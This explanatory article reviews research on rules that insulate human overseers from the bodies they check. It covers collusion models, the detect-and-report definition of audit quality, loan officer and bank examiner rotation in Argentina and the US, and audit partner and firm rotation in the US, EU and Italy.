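# Effectiveness of rules insulating overseers from the organizations they oversee

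## What insulation rules are meant to block

An overseer is a person or body that checks an organization and reports or corrects what is wrong. Auditors check company accounts, examiners check banks, regulators check whole industries, and inspectors general check the government departments in which they sit. They work for outsiders who cannot do the checking themselves, such as investors, depositors or the public. They also need something from the organization they check (the overseen party), or from politicians who care about the outcome. An insulation rule limits what the overseen party, or a politician acting for or against it, can do to the overseer. Some rules make auditors give up a client after a number of years. Others make officials wait before taking a job with a firm they regulated, or give them fixed terms so that nobody can fire them for an unwelcome finding.

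The law requires independence from many people and bodies, including judges, accountants, doctors, expert witnesses, journalists and the commissions that draw electoral districts, according to Conti-Brown's *Independence and Institutional Design* (2020). In everyday speech, he observes, the word is almost a synonym for integrity or expertise. That meaning is too vague to test. Whether a rule works depends on what it is supposed to stop, so this section starts with how an overseer goes wrong.

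### Three parties and a side deal

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole builds a simple model in which a principal cannot watch an agent and therefore hires a supervisor, who sees more and writes reports. His examples range from voters, a government and a regulated firm to a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. In the case he works through, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many were faulty.

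If the owner can see every payment among the three, she can get honest reports cheaply. She pays the engineer the same wage whatever the report contains, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and she docks the worker's pay for faulty parts. But if the worker can pay the engineer in secret, he offers the engineer a share of the money a bad report would cost him in exchange for a clean one, and both gain. The reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

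Tirole calls this an extreme case. If the owner can later observe something that tracks the true quality of the parts, she can tie the engineer's pay to it and regain some useful supervision. He also expects most hidden transfers to take forms other than cash, and he argues that long relationships help the two sides keep their bargain, which he says is why organizations use outside consultants and governments keep corps of civil servants who move from post to post.

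### Seven channels of influence

Outside the model, an overseer can receive a favour or a threat in several ways. The table gives an invented but ordinary example of each, with the rule lawmakers usually use to block it.

| Channel | An ordinary example | Rule aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A finance director picks the audit firm that asked the fewest awkward questions in its pitch | An independent committee or a public body makes the choice |
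| Fees | An audit firm earns more from giving a company tax advice than from auditing it | Bans or caps on non-audit services, meaning consulting, tax or other work for an audit client |
| Familiarity | After fifteen years with one client, an audit partner takes the controller's word for things | Forced rotation |
| Future jobs | A bank examiner hopes that the bank will hire her next year | A cooling-off period before certain jobs |
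| Information | A safety inspector reads the files that the plant manager chose to bring out | Legal rights of access, and pay high enough to recruit people who know what to ask for |
| Budget | Legislators friendly to an industry cut the funds of the agency that fined it | Levies or other funding outside annual appropriations |
| Dismissal | A minister fires an inspector whose report embarrassed the ministry | Fixed terms, and for-cause protection, which permits dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty |

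Fees and future jobs fit Tirole's model directly, since either can reward a soft report without an explicit bribe. Selection, budget and dismissal work mostly as threats. Familiarity needs no bargain, because the partner in the table may sincerely believe the controller. But it assumes there are people on both sides, which may not hold for AI-run organizations, in which AI systems make most operating decisions and conduct most dealings with outsiders. Information is the only channel that leaves the overseer's motives alone. Even an honest inspector will write an incorrect report if the organization chooses which files the inspector sees.

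The accounting profession classifies the same problems differently. IESBA, the international board that writes ethics standards for accountants, recognizes five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. These are mostly states the accountant can fall into, whereas a legal rule has to act on the route by which influence reaches the overseer. The two lists also don't match one to one. For instance, a ban on non-audit services removes a source of both self-interest and self-review, since a firm that designs a client's accounting system and then audits it is reviewing its own work.

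### Finding a problem and reporting it

The most useful definition in this field comes from auditing. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, treated the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and also reports it. Written as a formula, this is

Q = d × r

where d is the chance of discovering a problem that exists and r is the chance of reporting it once found. Strictly, her definition concerns the probability as the market assesses it, because investors cannot observe what an auditor found and kept quiet about. The formula carries over to examiners, regulators and inspectors without much strain.

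Because the two chances multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a value near zero for the other. An examiner who finds nine in ten problems but reports none has a quality of zero. Most insulation rules aim to raise r, but they sometimes lower d. Rotation, for example, brings in a new auditor who has no ties to the client but does not yet know where its problems are likely to be.

In an invented example, an auditor discovers 80% of problems before rotation (d = 0.8) and reports half of those (r = 0.5), so Q = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Rotation brings in a new auditor who doesn't know the organization, and d falls to 0.7. If r rises to 0.6, quality rises slightly, to 0.42. If r rises only to 0.55, quality falls to 0.385, and the rule has done harm even though it made the auditor more willing to report problems. The break-even point is r = 0.40 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. So a study showing that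 auditors became more independent after rotation would not establish whether audits got better.

The example separates d and r more cleanly than is realistic. An overseer who does not intend to report has little reason to look, and Tirole's analysis likewise suggests that collusion can reduce supervisors' effort as well as the truthfulness of their reports. A rule that raises r might therefore also raise d. How far that offsets the loss of experience is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between an audit of a multinational and an inspection of a loan file.

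### When an overseer speaks

What decides r? A simple condition covers much of it. An overseer who has found a problem will report it when the expected penalty for silence exceeds what silence earns:

p × L > B

Here p is the chance that the concealment is discovered, L is what the overseer then loses, and B is the benefit of keeping quiet, such as a retained client, a job offer or another term in office. The condition leaves out conscience. Many overseers report problems even when doing so hurts them, and the rules matter most for those who would not. A ban on consulting work reduces B. Rotation can also reduce B, because the client relationship has an end date. It raises p as well, because a successor may reveal what the overseer concealed.

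Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, describe and then criticize DeAngelo's own argument about the size of B and L. Auditing a new client is expensive at first and gets cheaper as the auditor learns. Competing firms therefore bid below cost for the first year and expect to earn the money back later. This gives the client leverage, because the auditor loses those later earnings if the client leaves. But an auditor caught covering for one client risks losing the others as well, so its earnings from them act as a kind of bond for good behaviour. A firm with many clients has more to lose, so on this reasoning large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

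Simunic and Stein were unconvinced by several steps. They pointed out that nobody had shown empirically that the learning curve was significant, and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* anything was very vague. The second objection still applies, because the bond gives an auditor a reason to report, but we need a further argument to conclude that it improves detection.

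Losing a client can matter a great deal to an auditor's partners in one city even when it hardly matters to the firm. In *Does Size Matter*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) found that the largest client of a Big Five audit firm accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies that the firm audited, whereas clients averaged around 8% at the level of the local office. They therefore looked for leniency at the local level, using 6,747 US companies in fiscal 1996 and the 499 offices that audited them. Among 2,439 companies showing signs of financial distress, the auditor had warned in 224 cases that the company might not survive the year. Clients that were large relative to their office were more likely to receive such a warning, whereas fear of losing fees, if it dominated, should have made warnings less likely, other things equal. These clients also had less room to massage their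 profits.

This is evidence that L can outweigh B without any new rule, and Francis sent it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was then proposing to restrict consulting by auditors. But the research design assumes that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients, and an average over hundreds of offices doesn't rule out a disastrous exception, as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron soon showed.

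The other term, p, looks small. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 misstatement cases it brought, or 17%. At that rate alone, and assuming the SEC already knew of the misstatement, L would have to be nearly six times B for reporting to be the auditor's better choice. The 17% figure could understate or overstate the deterrent. Many of the auditors in those cases will have been fooled rather than complicit, so a knowing auditor may face a higher chance of being charged, and lawsuits and departing clients add to the penalty. But many misstatements never reach the SEC. Kedia and colleagues also found that the SEC was significantly less likely to charge the largest audit firms. That may mean those firms do better audits, as DeAngelo's theory predicts, or that the firms with the biggest bonds are the least likely to forfeit them.

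### Independence from whom

Five of the seven channels usually carry pressure from the overseen party: selection, fees, familiarity, future jobs and information. The other two, budget and dismissal, usually carry pressure from politicians, who may be trying to help the overseen party, trying to harm it, or acting for unrelated reasons. As Metzger (2011) argues in *Designing Agency Independence*, how to make an agency independent therefore depends on what it should be independent from.

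A rule that blocks pressure from one source can do nothing about pressure from the other, or make it worse. If a legislature keeps threatening to cut a bank regulator's budget, funding the regulator through a levy on banks ends that threat. But the regulator then depends on banks for its income, which is a problem if a bank can switch to a rival regulator and take its payments with it. For-cause protection stops a president from firing a commissioner for being tough on an industry or for being too sympathetic to it, and it has no effect on a commissioner who hopes to work in that industry next year.

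Barkow, in *Insulating Agencies* (2011), makes a version of this complaint about American administrative law. Lawmakers often create an independent agency because they fear that an interest group will capture the agency and bend it to the group's own ends, but lawyers' conventional approach to such agencies largely ignores that reason. Barkow identifies five other design features as critical for resisting one-sided pressure, which the legal literature on independent agencies had mostly overlooked.

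For inspectors general, interference from politicians and interference from the overseen party have the same source. The overseen party is a government department, and in the United States the president appoints both the head of a large department and its inspector general, and can remove either. A rule that protects the inspector general from politicians therefore also provides protection from the department, while a weak rule leaves the office exposed to both.

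### How to tell whether a rule works

Nobody observes Q. Researchers use stand-ins, and each of them captures a different piece:

- Audit adjustments are corrections that an auditor makes a company accept before it publishes its accounts. They come closest to d × r, but outsiders rarely see them.
- Restatements are corrections to accounts already published. They reveal that an earlier audit missed or tolerated an error.
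- Accruals are the part of reported profit that rests on estimates and timing and not on cash. Unusually large ones suggest that the auditor let management stretch.
- Supervisory ratings are the grades that examiners give banks. A high grade may mean a sound bank or a soft examiner.
- Failures of banks or companies that had recently passed inspection are hard to argue with, but they are rare, and bad luck causes some of them.

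Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, tested fourteen common measures against 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 class-action lawsuits that alleged specific faults in audits. The comparison group was companies whose managers, but not auditors, had faced such actions. Restatements performed best, predicting all six of the most frequent allegations, including lack of independence from the client. Accruals also predicted all six when tested alone, but only one when the regression included the other measures. Small profits, which researchers often read as a sign of manipulation, were associated with fewer allegations. A study that judges an insulation rule by accruals alone therefore deserves less weight than one that uses restatements. This ranking is still limited because it relies on allegations, most of which ended in settlements, and on audits whose alleged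 faults had already been detected.

Part of the trouble is that an auditor's work is hard to separate from the client's, since a careful company can publish clean accounts even with a lazy auditor. *A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) describes audit quality as inextricably intertwined with the quality of the company's own reporting.

Restatements are also ambiguous in a way that matters particularly for rotation. If they rise after a rule takes effect, audits may have become worse, or new auditors may be finding misstatements that their predecessors concealed. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, partly avoid this problem by measuring how quickly misstatements are discovered. Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*,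 studied misstatements behind SEC enforcement releases between 1982 and 2012 and found that misconduct was more likely to end just after a company announced a change of auditor. This could be because the new auditors exposed the misconduct, or because the old ones resigned when they suspected trouble.

Counts of known failures can mislead because they leave out concealed ones. Suppose there are 100 failures of oversight a year and 20% surface, giving 20 known cases. A good rule that cut failures to 80 and doubled the share that surfaces would raise the number of known cases to 32. A bad rule that helped people hide failures would lower the number of known cases and so look like an improvement.

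Legislatures write insulation rules after scandals, when fear has already made auditors and managers behave better, and they tend to write many at once. In July 2002, months after Enron's collapse, the U.S. Congress enacted the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, whose eleven titles cover most of the channels in the table. The first title created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The board has five full-time members, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified accountants. Members serve five-year terms, may not share in any accounting firm's profits, and can be removed early only if the SEC shows good cause. The board collects fees to support its work. The second title restricts the other services that auditors may sell to audit clients, requires audit partners to rotate, and limits audits of companies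 whose senior officers recently came from the audit firm. Congress ordered only a study of rotating whole audit firms. Other sections deal with company audit committees, improper influence on audits, management's assessment of internal controls, protection for employees who report fraud, and heavier criminal penalties.

If accounts improved in 2004, the cause could have been any of these provisions or the memory of Enron. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, so a researcher who relies on one will credit whichever rule they are studying. Research on regulatory capture has faced a similar problem. The conclusion of the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* dismisses simple correlations between measures of special interest and regulatory outcomes, which were common in the older literature, as no longer good enough. More persuasive studies compare organizations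 that became subject to a rule at different dates, or that an arbitrary schedule assigned to different overseers.

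## Rotating loan officers and bank examiners

Forced rotation brings in someone without ties to the people being checked. It also means the current overseer knows that a successor will soon read the same files and may reveal anything the current one concealed. The effect of this knowledge is hard to study because organizations often move staff in response to trouble, and a researcher then can't tell whether the move or the trouble changed the reports. A bank in Argentina moved many of its loan officers on a fixed schedule, which avoids much of this problem.

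### Why a successor makes silence riskier

Like an outside overseer, a loan officer has to find problems and report them, but she also recommends how much to lend. If a firm she has handled for two years gets into trouble, reporting it shows her managers that she is alert, but it also suggests that she lent badly. If the report would hurt her reputation more than help it, she does better to keep quiet and hope that the firm recovers.

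An officer who has just taken over the firm's account has no such worry. She didn't set the terms of the loan, so reporting bad news only makes her look perceptive. The departing officer can foresee that if her successor reports the trouble, managers will conclude that she lent badly and also failed to notice, so she would rather admit to the bad loan herself.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, turn this reasoning into a model, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loan stays sound 80% of the time, and an unskilled officer's 20%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 75% of the time and an unskilled one 25%. Managers expect officers to report what they notice, and a successor reports any trouble she finds. The managers then estimate how likely it is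 that the first officer is skilled:

| First officer | Successor | Estimated chance that the first officer is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Reports trouble | Makes no difference | 43% |
| Reports nothing | There is none | 52% |
| Reports nothing | Also reports nothing | 62% |
| Reports nothing | Reports trouble | 8% |

With no successor coming, an officer who knows of trouble prefers silence (52%) to reporting it (43%). A successor has an even chance of noticing the trouble. Silence is then worth 62% if the successor misses it and 8% if the successor notices, an average of 35%, so reporting becomes the better choice. Rotation raises both p, the chance that a concealment comes out, and L, the loss when it does, in the condition p × L > B.

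The model also implies that officers become candid late in their assignments. In the middle of an assignment, an officer still gains by waiting, because a troubled firm may recover without anyone learning of the trouble. She has less reason to wait as her departure approaches, because the firm has less time to recover.

### The Argentine bank

The bank was the Argentine operation of a large multinational, and its written policy recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years. Managers applied the policy loosely. During the first two and a half years, an officer had less than a 5% chance each month of losing a given firm. Among relationships that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months. Officers could therefore predict when they were likely to lose a firm, and that period depended only on when they had taken it on.

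Hertzberg and colleagues collected the bank's internal records on 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers, starting in December 1997, and limited their main analysis to the years up to 2001. Each month the officer rated every firm's risk from 1 (safest) to 5, with discretion over the first three grades. Argentina's central bank kept a registry of all banks' ratings of their borrowers. Since the median firm borrowed from seven banks, the researchers could compare an officer's rating with other banks' ratings of the same firm in the same month. If the firm was deteriorating, the other banks' ratings should have worsened too.

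They then measured how well the officer's rating predicted default over the next twelve months, beyond what the other banks' ratings already predicted. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. By the end of the second year the gap had disappeared, so the ratings no longer separated good borrowers from bad ones. Late in the third year the gap was 28 points. Officers had become too optimistic, and they corrected this by downgrading firms as rotation approached.

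Learning can't easily explain a fall followed by a sharp rise. The rise also occurred among officers who ended up keeping their firms, so the prospect of rotation was enough to produce it. As a placebo test, the researchers used a second rating, which an algorithm calculated from financial statements, repayment history and collateral. The officer had no discretion over this rating, and its accuracy showed no pattern around the three-year mark.

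Officers had to collect the figures for this computer rating every month. Hertzberg and colleagues take its steadiness as a sign that officers kept gathering information but withheld some of it, which would mean that the prospect of rotation changed reporting (r) but not discovery (d). This inference is weaker than the others, because an officer can collect a balance sheet every month without asking the owner any hard questions.

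The officers' career records support the account of motives. Nearly all the officers stayed with the bank, so the researchers could measure an officer's standing by the number of firms and the total lending she later managed. Downgrading a firm in the third year reduced the number of firms an officer managed by 15%, while downgrading one soon after taking it over had no such effect. If a successor downgraded the firm, the previous officer lost more than if she had done it herself. The working paper, which preceded a 2010 journal version, puts that loss at two to four times as large in its introduction but four to five times as large in its career results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Officers behaved as if they understood the effect, since downgrades were ten times as likely in the third year as after a handover.

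Unlike their younger colleagues, officers in the oldest quarter (over 38 at this bank) did not change their ratings as rotation approached. Neither downgrading a firm nor being exposed by a successor significantly damaged their careers. Hertzberg and colleagues expected this, because one more piece of bad news matters less to someone with a long record. The exception makes the result harder to apply to regulators, since the people who lead examinations of large banks are likely to be experienced.

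The three-year limit also left a long period in which officers' ratings were close to useless, including at the end of their second year. Because every officer worked under the same policy, the study cannot show what they would have done under a two-year limit or with no limit.

### Rotation rules for bank examiners

Bank regulators rotate staff mainly to guard against familiarity, and the Argentine results don't bear directly on that concern. Hertzberg and colleagues argue that collusion with borrowers does not explain the loan officers' behavior. If it did, downgrading a borrower in the middle of a relationship should have been the clearest proof of an officer's honesty, but it hurt officers' careers.

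An examiner also hasn't made the loans she is examining, but she does have her past ratings to defend. If she rated a bank sound last year and it is plainly weak now, a harsh report may lead people to ask what she missed. To that extent she is like the loan officer, with reason to fear what a successor might report.

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the three handled problems their examiners had found. Its report, *Bank Supervision* (2024), draws on interviews with 109 examiners and files on 60 institutions.

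The FDIC already required its examiners in charge, who lead examinations, to rotate, but not the case managers for its largest banks. A case manager works from a regional office, is the bank's main contact, reviews the examiners' reports and coordinates the agency's communications with the bank. GAO reported that the Federal Reserve and the OCC require staff in similar roles to rotate every five years.

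The gap matters because a manager who edits examiners' reports can undo an honest examiner's work. Rotating examiners does little good if that manager stays with the same bank for a decade. For two of the four banks that GAO chose for examiner interviews, examiners said managers had changed or deleted substantial findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge did not learn that findings had been removed until he or she saw the final report, when the agency was sharing it with the bank. Examiners also described informal, possibly improper meetings between case managers and banks.

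But these accounts come from a few anonymous interviews, and the interference did not always favour the bank, since in one case managers added a violation that the examiners' papers did not support. This is a problem with how the agency makes decisions, and rotation would not obviously fix it. GAO separately recommended requiring managers to meet with the examination team and consult it before changing its findings, which seems a more direct remedy.

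The FDIC rejected the rotation proposal, replying that case managers are themselves one of its defences against capture because they check the work of examiners who spend time inside banks. It added that the Federal Reserve and the OCC have no equivalent post, so it could not tell which jobs GAO had used for comparison. GAO conceded that case managers need not be on site and that rotating all of them could be onerous, and it narrowed the proposal to those who handle the largest banks. It repeated the request in a 2026 letter to the FDIC's chair, according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026), and in June the ABA Banking Journal (2026) still listed rotation among the steps the FDIC had not taken.

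The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which examines banks for compliance with consumer law, accepted rotation more readily. Its inspector general found that the bureau had no formal policy on rotating examiners. According to Orrick's *CFPB limits examiner term limits to five years*, the New York and San Francisco offices had written policies requiring some staff to rotate every five years, while Atlanta and Chicago relied on what they called natural turnover. The bureau agreed to adopt a five-year limit for lead examiners and field managers and a tool for tracking assignments.

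None of this evidence measures whether rotation improves supervision, so the best quantitative evidence for rotating bank supervisors comes from loan officers. GAO based its argument on interviews, general standards for internal control and its own earlier work on capture. Comparing CFPB regions with and without a written policy could have provided rough evidence, although the regions had chosen their own policies and might have differed in other ways.

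### When the next examiner is simply stricter

A successor's bad report exposes the previous examiner only if the two would have judged the same facts alike, and often they would not. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each confidential rating from earlier ratings, financial data and market data. These predictions explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers treated the rest as a mixture of private information and the examiner's own judgement.

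Part of the remainder was consistent across the banks that an examiner rated. A one-unit increase in an examiner's measured strictness predicted ratings a quarter of a grade harsher at the other banks he or she examined. After a rating one grade harsher than predicted, a bank's assets shrank by 5.9% and its capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. After an unexpectedly lenient rating, bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average level of 1.3%.

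Lasting differences like these are an argument for rotation, because it keeps a bank from having the same lenient examiner indefinitely. They also make a successor's downgrade weaker evidence that the previous examiner hid something. A strict examiner may downgrade a bank that a lenient but honest predecessor rated well. If managers treat every such downgrade as proof of concealment, they will punish honest examiners, and examiners will fear strict successors whether or not they have anything to hide. An agency can reduce the problem by comparing each examiner's ratings with that examiner's usual level, but this requires the kind of records that the CFPB was not systematically keeping.

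Rotation cannot correct leniency that all examiners share, because in a lenient period an examiner's successor is likely to be lenient too. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that average strictness varied widely over time, with a low point during the financial crisis, a peak in 2014 and renewed leniency before the bank failures of 2023.

### What a departing overseer takes along

At the Argentine bank, inexperience did little visible harm to the ratings, since those from incoming officers were as informative as those from the officers they replaced. But conditions there made it easier for a newcomer to take over. The borrowers were small and medium-sized firms, the officers all worked in one building, and the outgoing officer had just recorded the bad news, so the newcomer inherited an unusually honest record.

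*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) describes two conflicting effects of rotation and links the useful one to hard information, meaning facts that managers can verify. Managers can use these facts to check whether a successor has worked on the cases she inherited, which gives her a reason to investigate them. Soft information, such as a sense of whether a finance director is telling the truth, is harder to check and pass on.

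Bank supervision seems to depend on both kinds of information. The 70–80% that Beyhaghi and colleagues could predict from data would largely remain after a change of examiner, but the rest is more easily lost. Examiners based more than 50 miles from a bank gave ratings closer to the statistical prediction, which the researchers interpret as a sign that distant examiners pick up less private information. If new examiners also pick up less, rotation loses some of that information, though the measured effect of distance was small, at 0.033 of a rating grade.

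Evidence on staff turnover looks less favorable to rotation. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang found in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* that Brazilian banks with higher turnover had smaller buffers against losses and lower profits. The effects were stronger where turnover removed experience and expertise. But turnover is an imperfect comparison, because a rotated examiner still works for the agency and colleagues can still consult them.

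The case for rotation looks strongest where one person controls what gets reported, the facts are easy to verify and the rest of the team stays. A large bank's case manager controls what gets reported, and the rest of the team usually stays when the manager rotates. GAO notes that supervisors had identified liquidity problems at Signature in the five years before it failed, so finding problems was not the obvious weakness in 2023. If supervisors already know about the problems, a greater willingness to act on them is worth losing some of one manager's knowledge. For a lone examiner at a small bank with poor records, rotation could easily do more harm than good.

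A fixed five-year limit may also be a poor way to use the threat of exposure. If examiners behave like the Argentine officers, they will be least candid in the middle of the term and most candid just before they leave. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest making rotation random, because the threat alone changed officers' reports and an organization could then move fewer people. Alternatively, a regulator could leave the regular examiner in place and have someone unfamiliar with the banks re-examine a random sample each year. The second examiner would miss some of the soft information, but the regular examiner would not know in advance which banks would be re-examined, so could not safely be lenient with any of them.

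## Rotating audit partners and audit firms

The loan officers in Argentina and the successors who might expose them reported to the same managers, who wanted to hear about bad loans. An audit firm's managers have less reason to welcome news of a bad audit. If a new audit partner discovers that her predecessor let a client overstate its profits, correcting the accounts may damage the firm's reputation, provoke a lawsuit and drive away the client. It therefore matters whether a rule replaces only the partner who leads the audit, so that a colleague takes over, or replaces the whole firm with a competitor.

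### The rules in the United States and Europe

American audit partners have rotated since the 1970s, when their professional body adopted the practice after congressional investigations of the industry. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a lead partner could normally stay for up to seven years and come back after two. The SEC's rules under the act allow five consecutive years, followed by five years away. The same limits apply to the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) describe a dispute over the length of the break. Many large audit firms wanted a shorter one, especially for review partners. Other commentators warned that a partner could stay on as the client's "relationship partner" during a short break and then take the lead again.

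The European Union requires public-interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers, to rotate both audit partners and audit firms. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) sets out the time limits, which member states may shorten. Italy had a stricter rule before the EU introduced its own.

| | Audit partners | Audit firms |
|---|---|---|
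| United States | Five years, then five away | No limit |
| European Union | Seven years, then three away | Ten years, then four away; up to 20 years with a public tender, or 24 if two or more firms audit jointly |
| Italy, 2006–2012 | Six years | Nine years |

The EU limit on audit firms took effect in June 2016, and transition periods gave some companies until 2024 to comply. The limit is weakened considerably by extensions, which let a company that holds a tender in year ten keep its audit firm for twenty years. The first partner hands over to a colleague after year seven at the latest, but a competing firm doesn't see the company's books until year 21. By then, few people will care about problems the first partner overlooked.

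In the United States, the PCAOB explored a similar rule, but the House of Representatives voted against the idea in July 2013. That December, Tysiac's *Preliminary EU agreement includes audit firm rotation* reported that, according to a board member, the proposal had met legislative pushback and was not a focus of the board's work. The board dropped it in early 2014 under political pressure, according to *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020). The paper also describes the EU's ten-year limit as a watered-down version of an initial six-year proposal.

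### Changing the partner

Researchers have studied partner rotation far more than the rotation of bank examiners, but their findings conflict. Gipper and colleagues list studies of mandatory rotation, some of which found better audits, some worse audits and some no change.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found one of the clearer benefits of partner rotation in China. They counted audit adjustments, which correct the accounts before publication, across 6,341 company-years (one company's accounts for one year). Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year before a mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. They attribute the first increase to the departing partner wanting to avoid the embarrassment of a successor finding the errors. The loan officers in Argentina behaved similarly as their own rotation approached.

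More adjustments don't always mean a better audit, because auditors also make more of them when a company submits worse drafts. A company might well submit worse drafts to a new partner, hoping that someone who doesn't know the business will miss the problems. But it has no obvious reason to do this in the old partner's final year, so the result for that year is more convincing than the result for the new partner.

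The American evidence looks quite different. Gipper and colleagues used confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 companies that six large firms audited between 2008 and 2014. The records include 3,852 changes of lead partner, and the five-year limit accounted for 62% of them, or roughly 2,400. They found no sign that audits got worse over a partner's term or better when a new partner arrived. They checked accruals, accounts later restated, warnings that a company might not survive, scores that estimate the likelihood of fraud, and faults found by PCAOB inspectors and the firms' own reviewers.

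Companies did, however, announce more restatements in the two years after a new partner took over. The accounts that needed correcting did not come disproportionately from late in a partner's term. This suggests that new partners found old errors, but that their predecessors had not become more lenient over time. The paper's abstract reports "little support for fresh-look benefits", which seems slightly too dismissive, since a fresh look is supposed to find a predecessor's errors.

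### Why the two studies differ

The findings probably differ partly because the studies used different data. Audit adjustments happen before a company publishes its accounts. If an American partner in her last year with a client made it correct its profit figure, the published accounts would be right and most of the American measures would not detect the correction. The effect found in China could therefore also exist in the United States without appearing in the data.

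Gipper and colleagues argue that their tests were sensitive enough because they could have detected a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's total assets per year of a partner's term. However, accruals did worse than restatements in Rajgopal and colleagues' comparison of measures. Restatements and inspection findings are more informative, but they are rare, so a modest effect on them is hard to detect.

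Publicity may also matter. Research on partners outside the United States generally depends on laws that require audit firms to disclose who led the audit, whereas American firms did not have to name their partners until 2017. If the public knows who signed the accounts, a correction by the next partner damages the signer's public reputation, which makes L larger in the condition p × L > B. American partners in the years studied had a reputation to protect within their firm but not much of one outside it. Nobody has isolated this effect by comparing the two countries, which also differ in how often investors sue and how closely regulators inspect. Gipper and colleagues suggest that strong American oversight and a limit as short as five years keep audits from deteriorating much in the first place.

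Audit firms also make the change of partner less abrupt. For large and complex clients, they choose the next partner well in advance to "shadow" the outgoing one before taking over. The PCAOB records are consistent with this: at these clients, total partner hours were relatively high in the final year of a term, and the new partner's hours did not jump afterwards as they did at smaller clients. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client and therefore the chance of discovering a problem (d). But a partner who followed the last audit closely may have already accepted its judgements, and criticizing it would mean criticizing work she watched being done. Firms may also promote the new partner from within the same audit team, as Horton and colleagues point out, which ties the two partners even more closely.

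At least some audit firms seem to remove partners who do bad work rather than protect them. Gipper and colleagues looked at partners who left a client before their five years were up, and separated departures with an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, from those without one. Restatements and adverse inspection findings were significantly more common in the year before an unexplained departure. These results are also a reason for caution about studies that mix voluntary and forced rotations.

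### Changing the whole firm

A new audit firm brings its own staff and methods and has no past opinion on the client to defend. Federsel tested whether changing firms leads to a different audit by examining key audit matters, the short list of difficult issues that European auditors must describe in their published reports. A typical matter might be the value of an acquired business or the timing of revenue. He compared each report with the previous year's and counted the topics that were new, retained or omitted. His sample covered 6,103 company-years from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022.

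The topics changed considerably when a new firm took over but only slightly when a new partner did. Whether the rotation was mandatory or voluntary made little difference. The change occurred only in the year of the rotation, and there were signs that auditors who stayed longer raised fewer new topics. Federsel also cites a study of South African audits by Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Maroun (2023), which likewise found that key audit matters changed after a change of firm but not after a change of partner.

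Federsel takes this as evidence of a fresh look and as an argument for firm rotation. The evidence for a fresh look is stronger than the case for rotation. He suggests that audit firms standardize their work internally, so two firms could describe the same company differently because they use different templates. A new firm that dropped the most important matter from the list would also count as having changed it. The study shows that a new firm pays attention to different things, or at least writes about different things, but it can't show whether the new firm catches more errors.

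Italy offers a closer test of audit quality. It has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, and in 2006 it also limited how long a partner could serve. Horton and colleagues used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two rules. They measured accruals and revenue that the company's circumstances did not explain, and how closely share prices followed reported earnings, to gauge whether investors trusted the figures.

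A change of partner was associated with a fall of 26% to 36% in the unexplained amounts. After accounting for partner changes, the researchers found no further improvement from a change of firm. Share prices followed earnings more closely after a new partner arrived and less closely after a new firm did, though this difference disappeared in a comparison of only the year of the rotation with the year before. Before 2006, when Italy rotated only firms, changes of firm were also largely unrelated to these measures.

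Horton and colleagues offer two explanations with opposite policy implications. The disruption of changing firms may cancel the benefit of the new partner who comes with it, in which case firm rotation is a waste. Or partner rotation may have worked in Italy because firms rotated too. A partner who knows that a competitor will take over the audit in a few years has more to fear than one whose firm will keep the client indefinitely. The second explanation would account for the weak American results, since American firms never have to rotate. Italy never required partner rotation on its own, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

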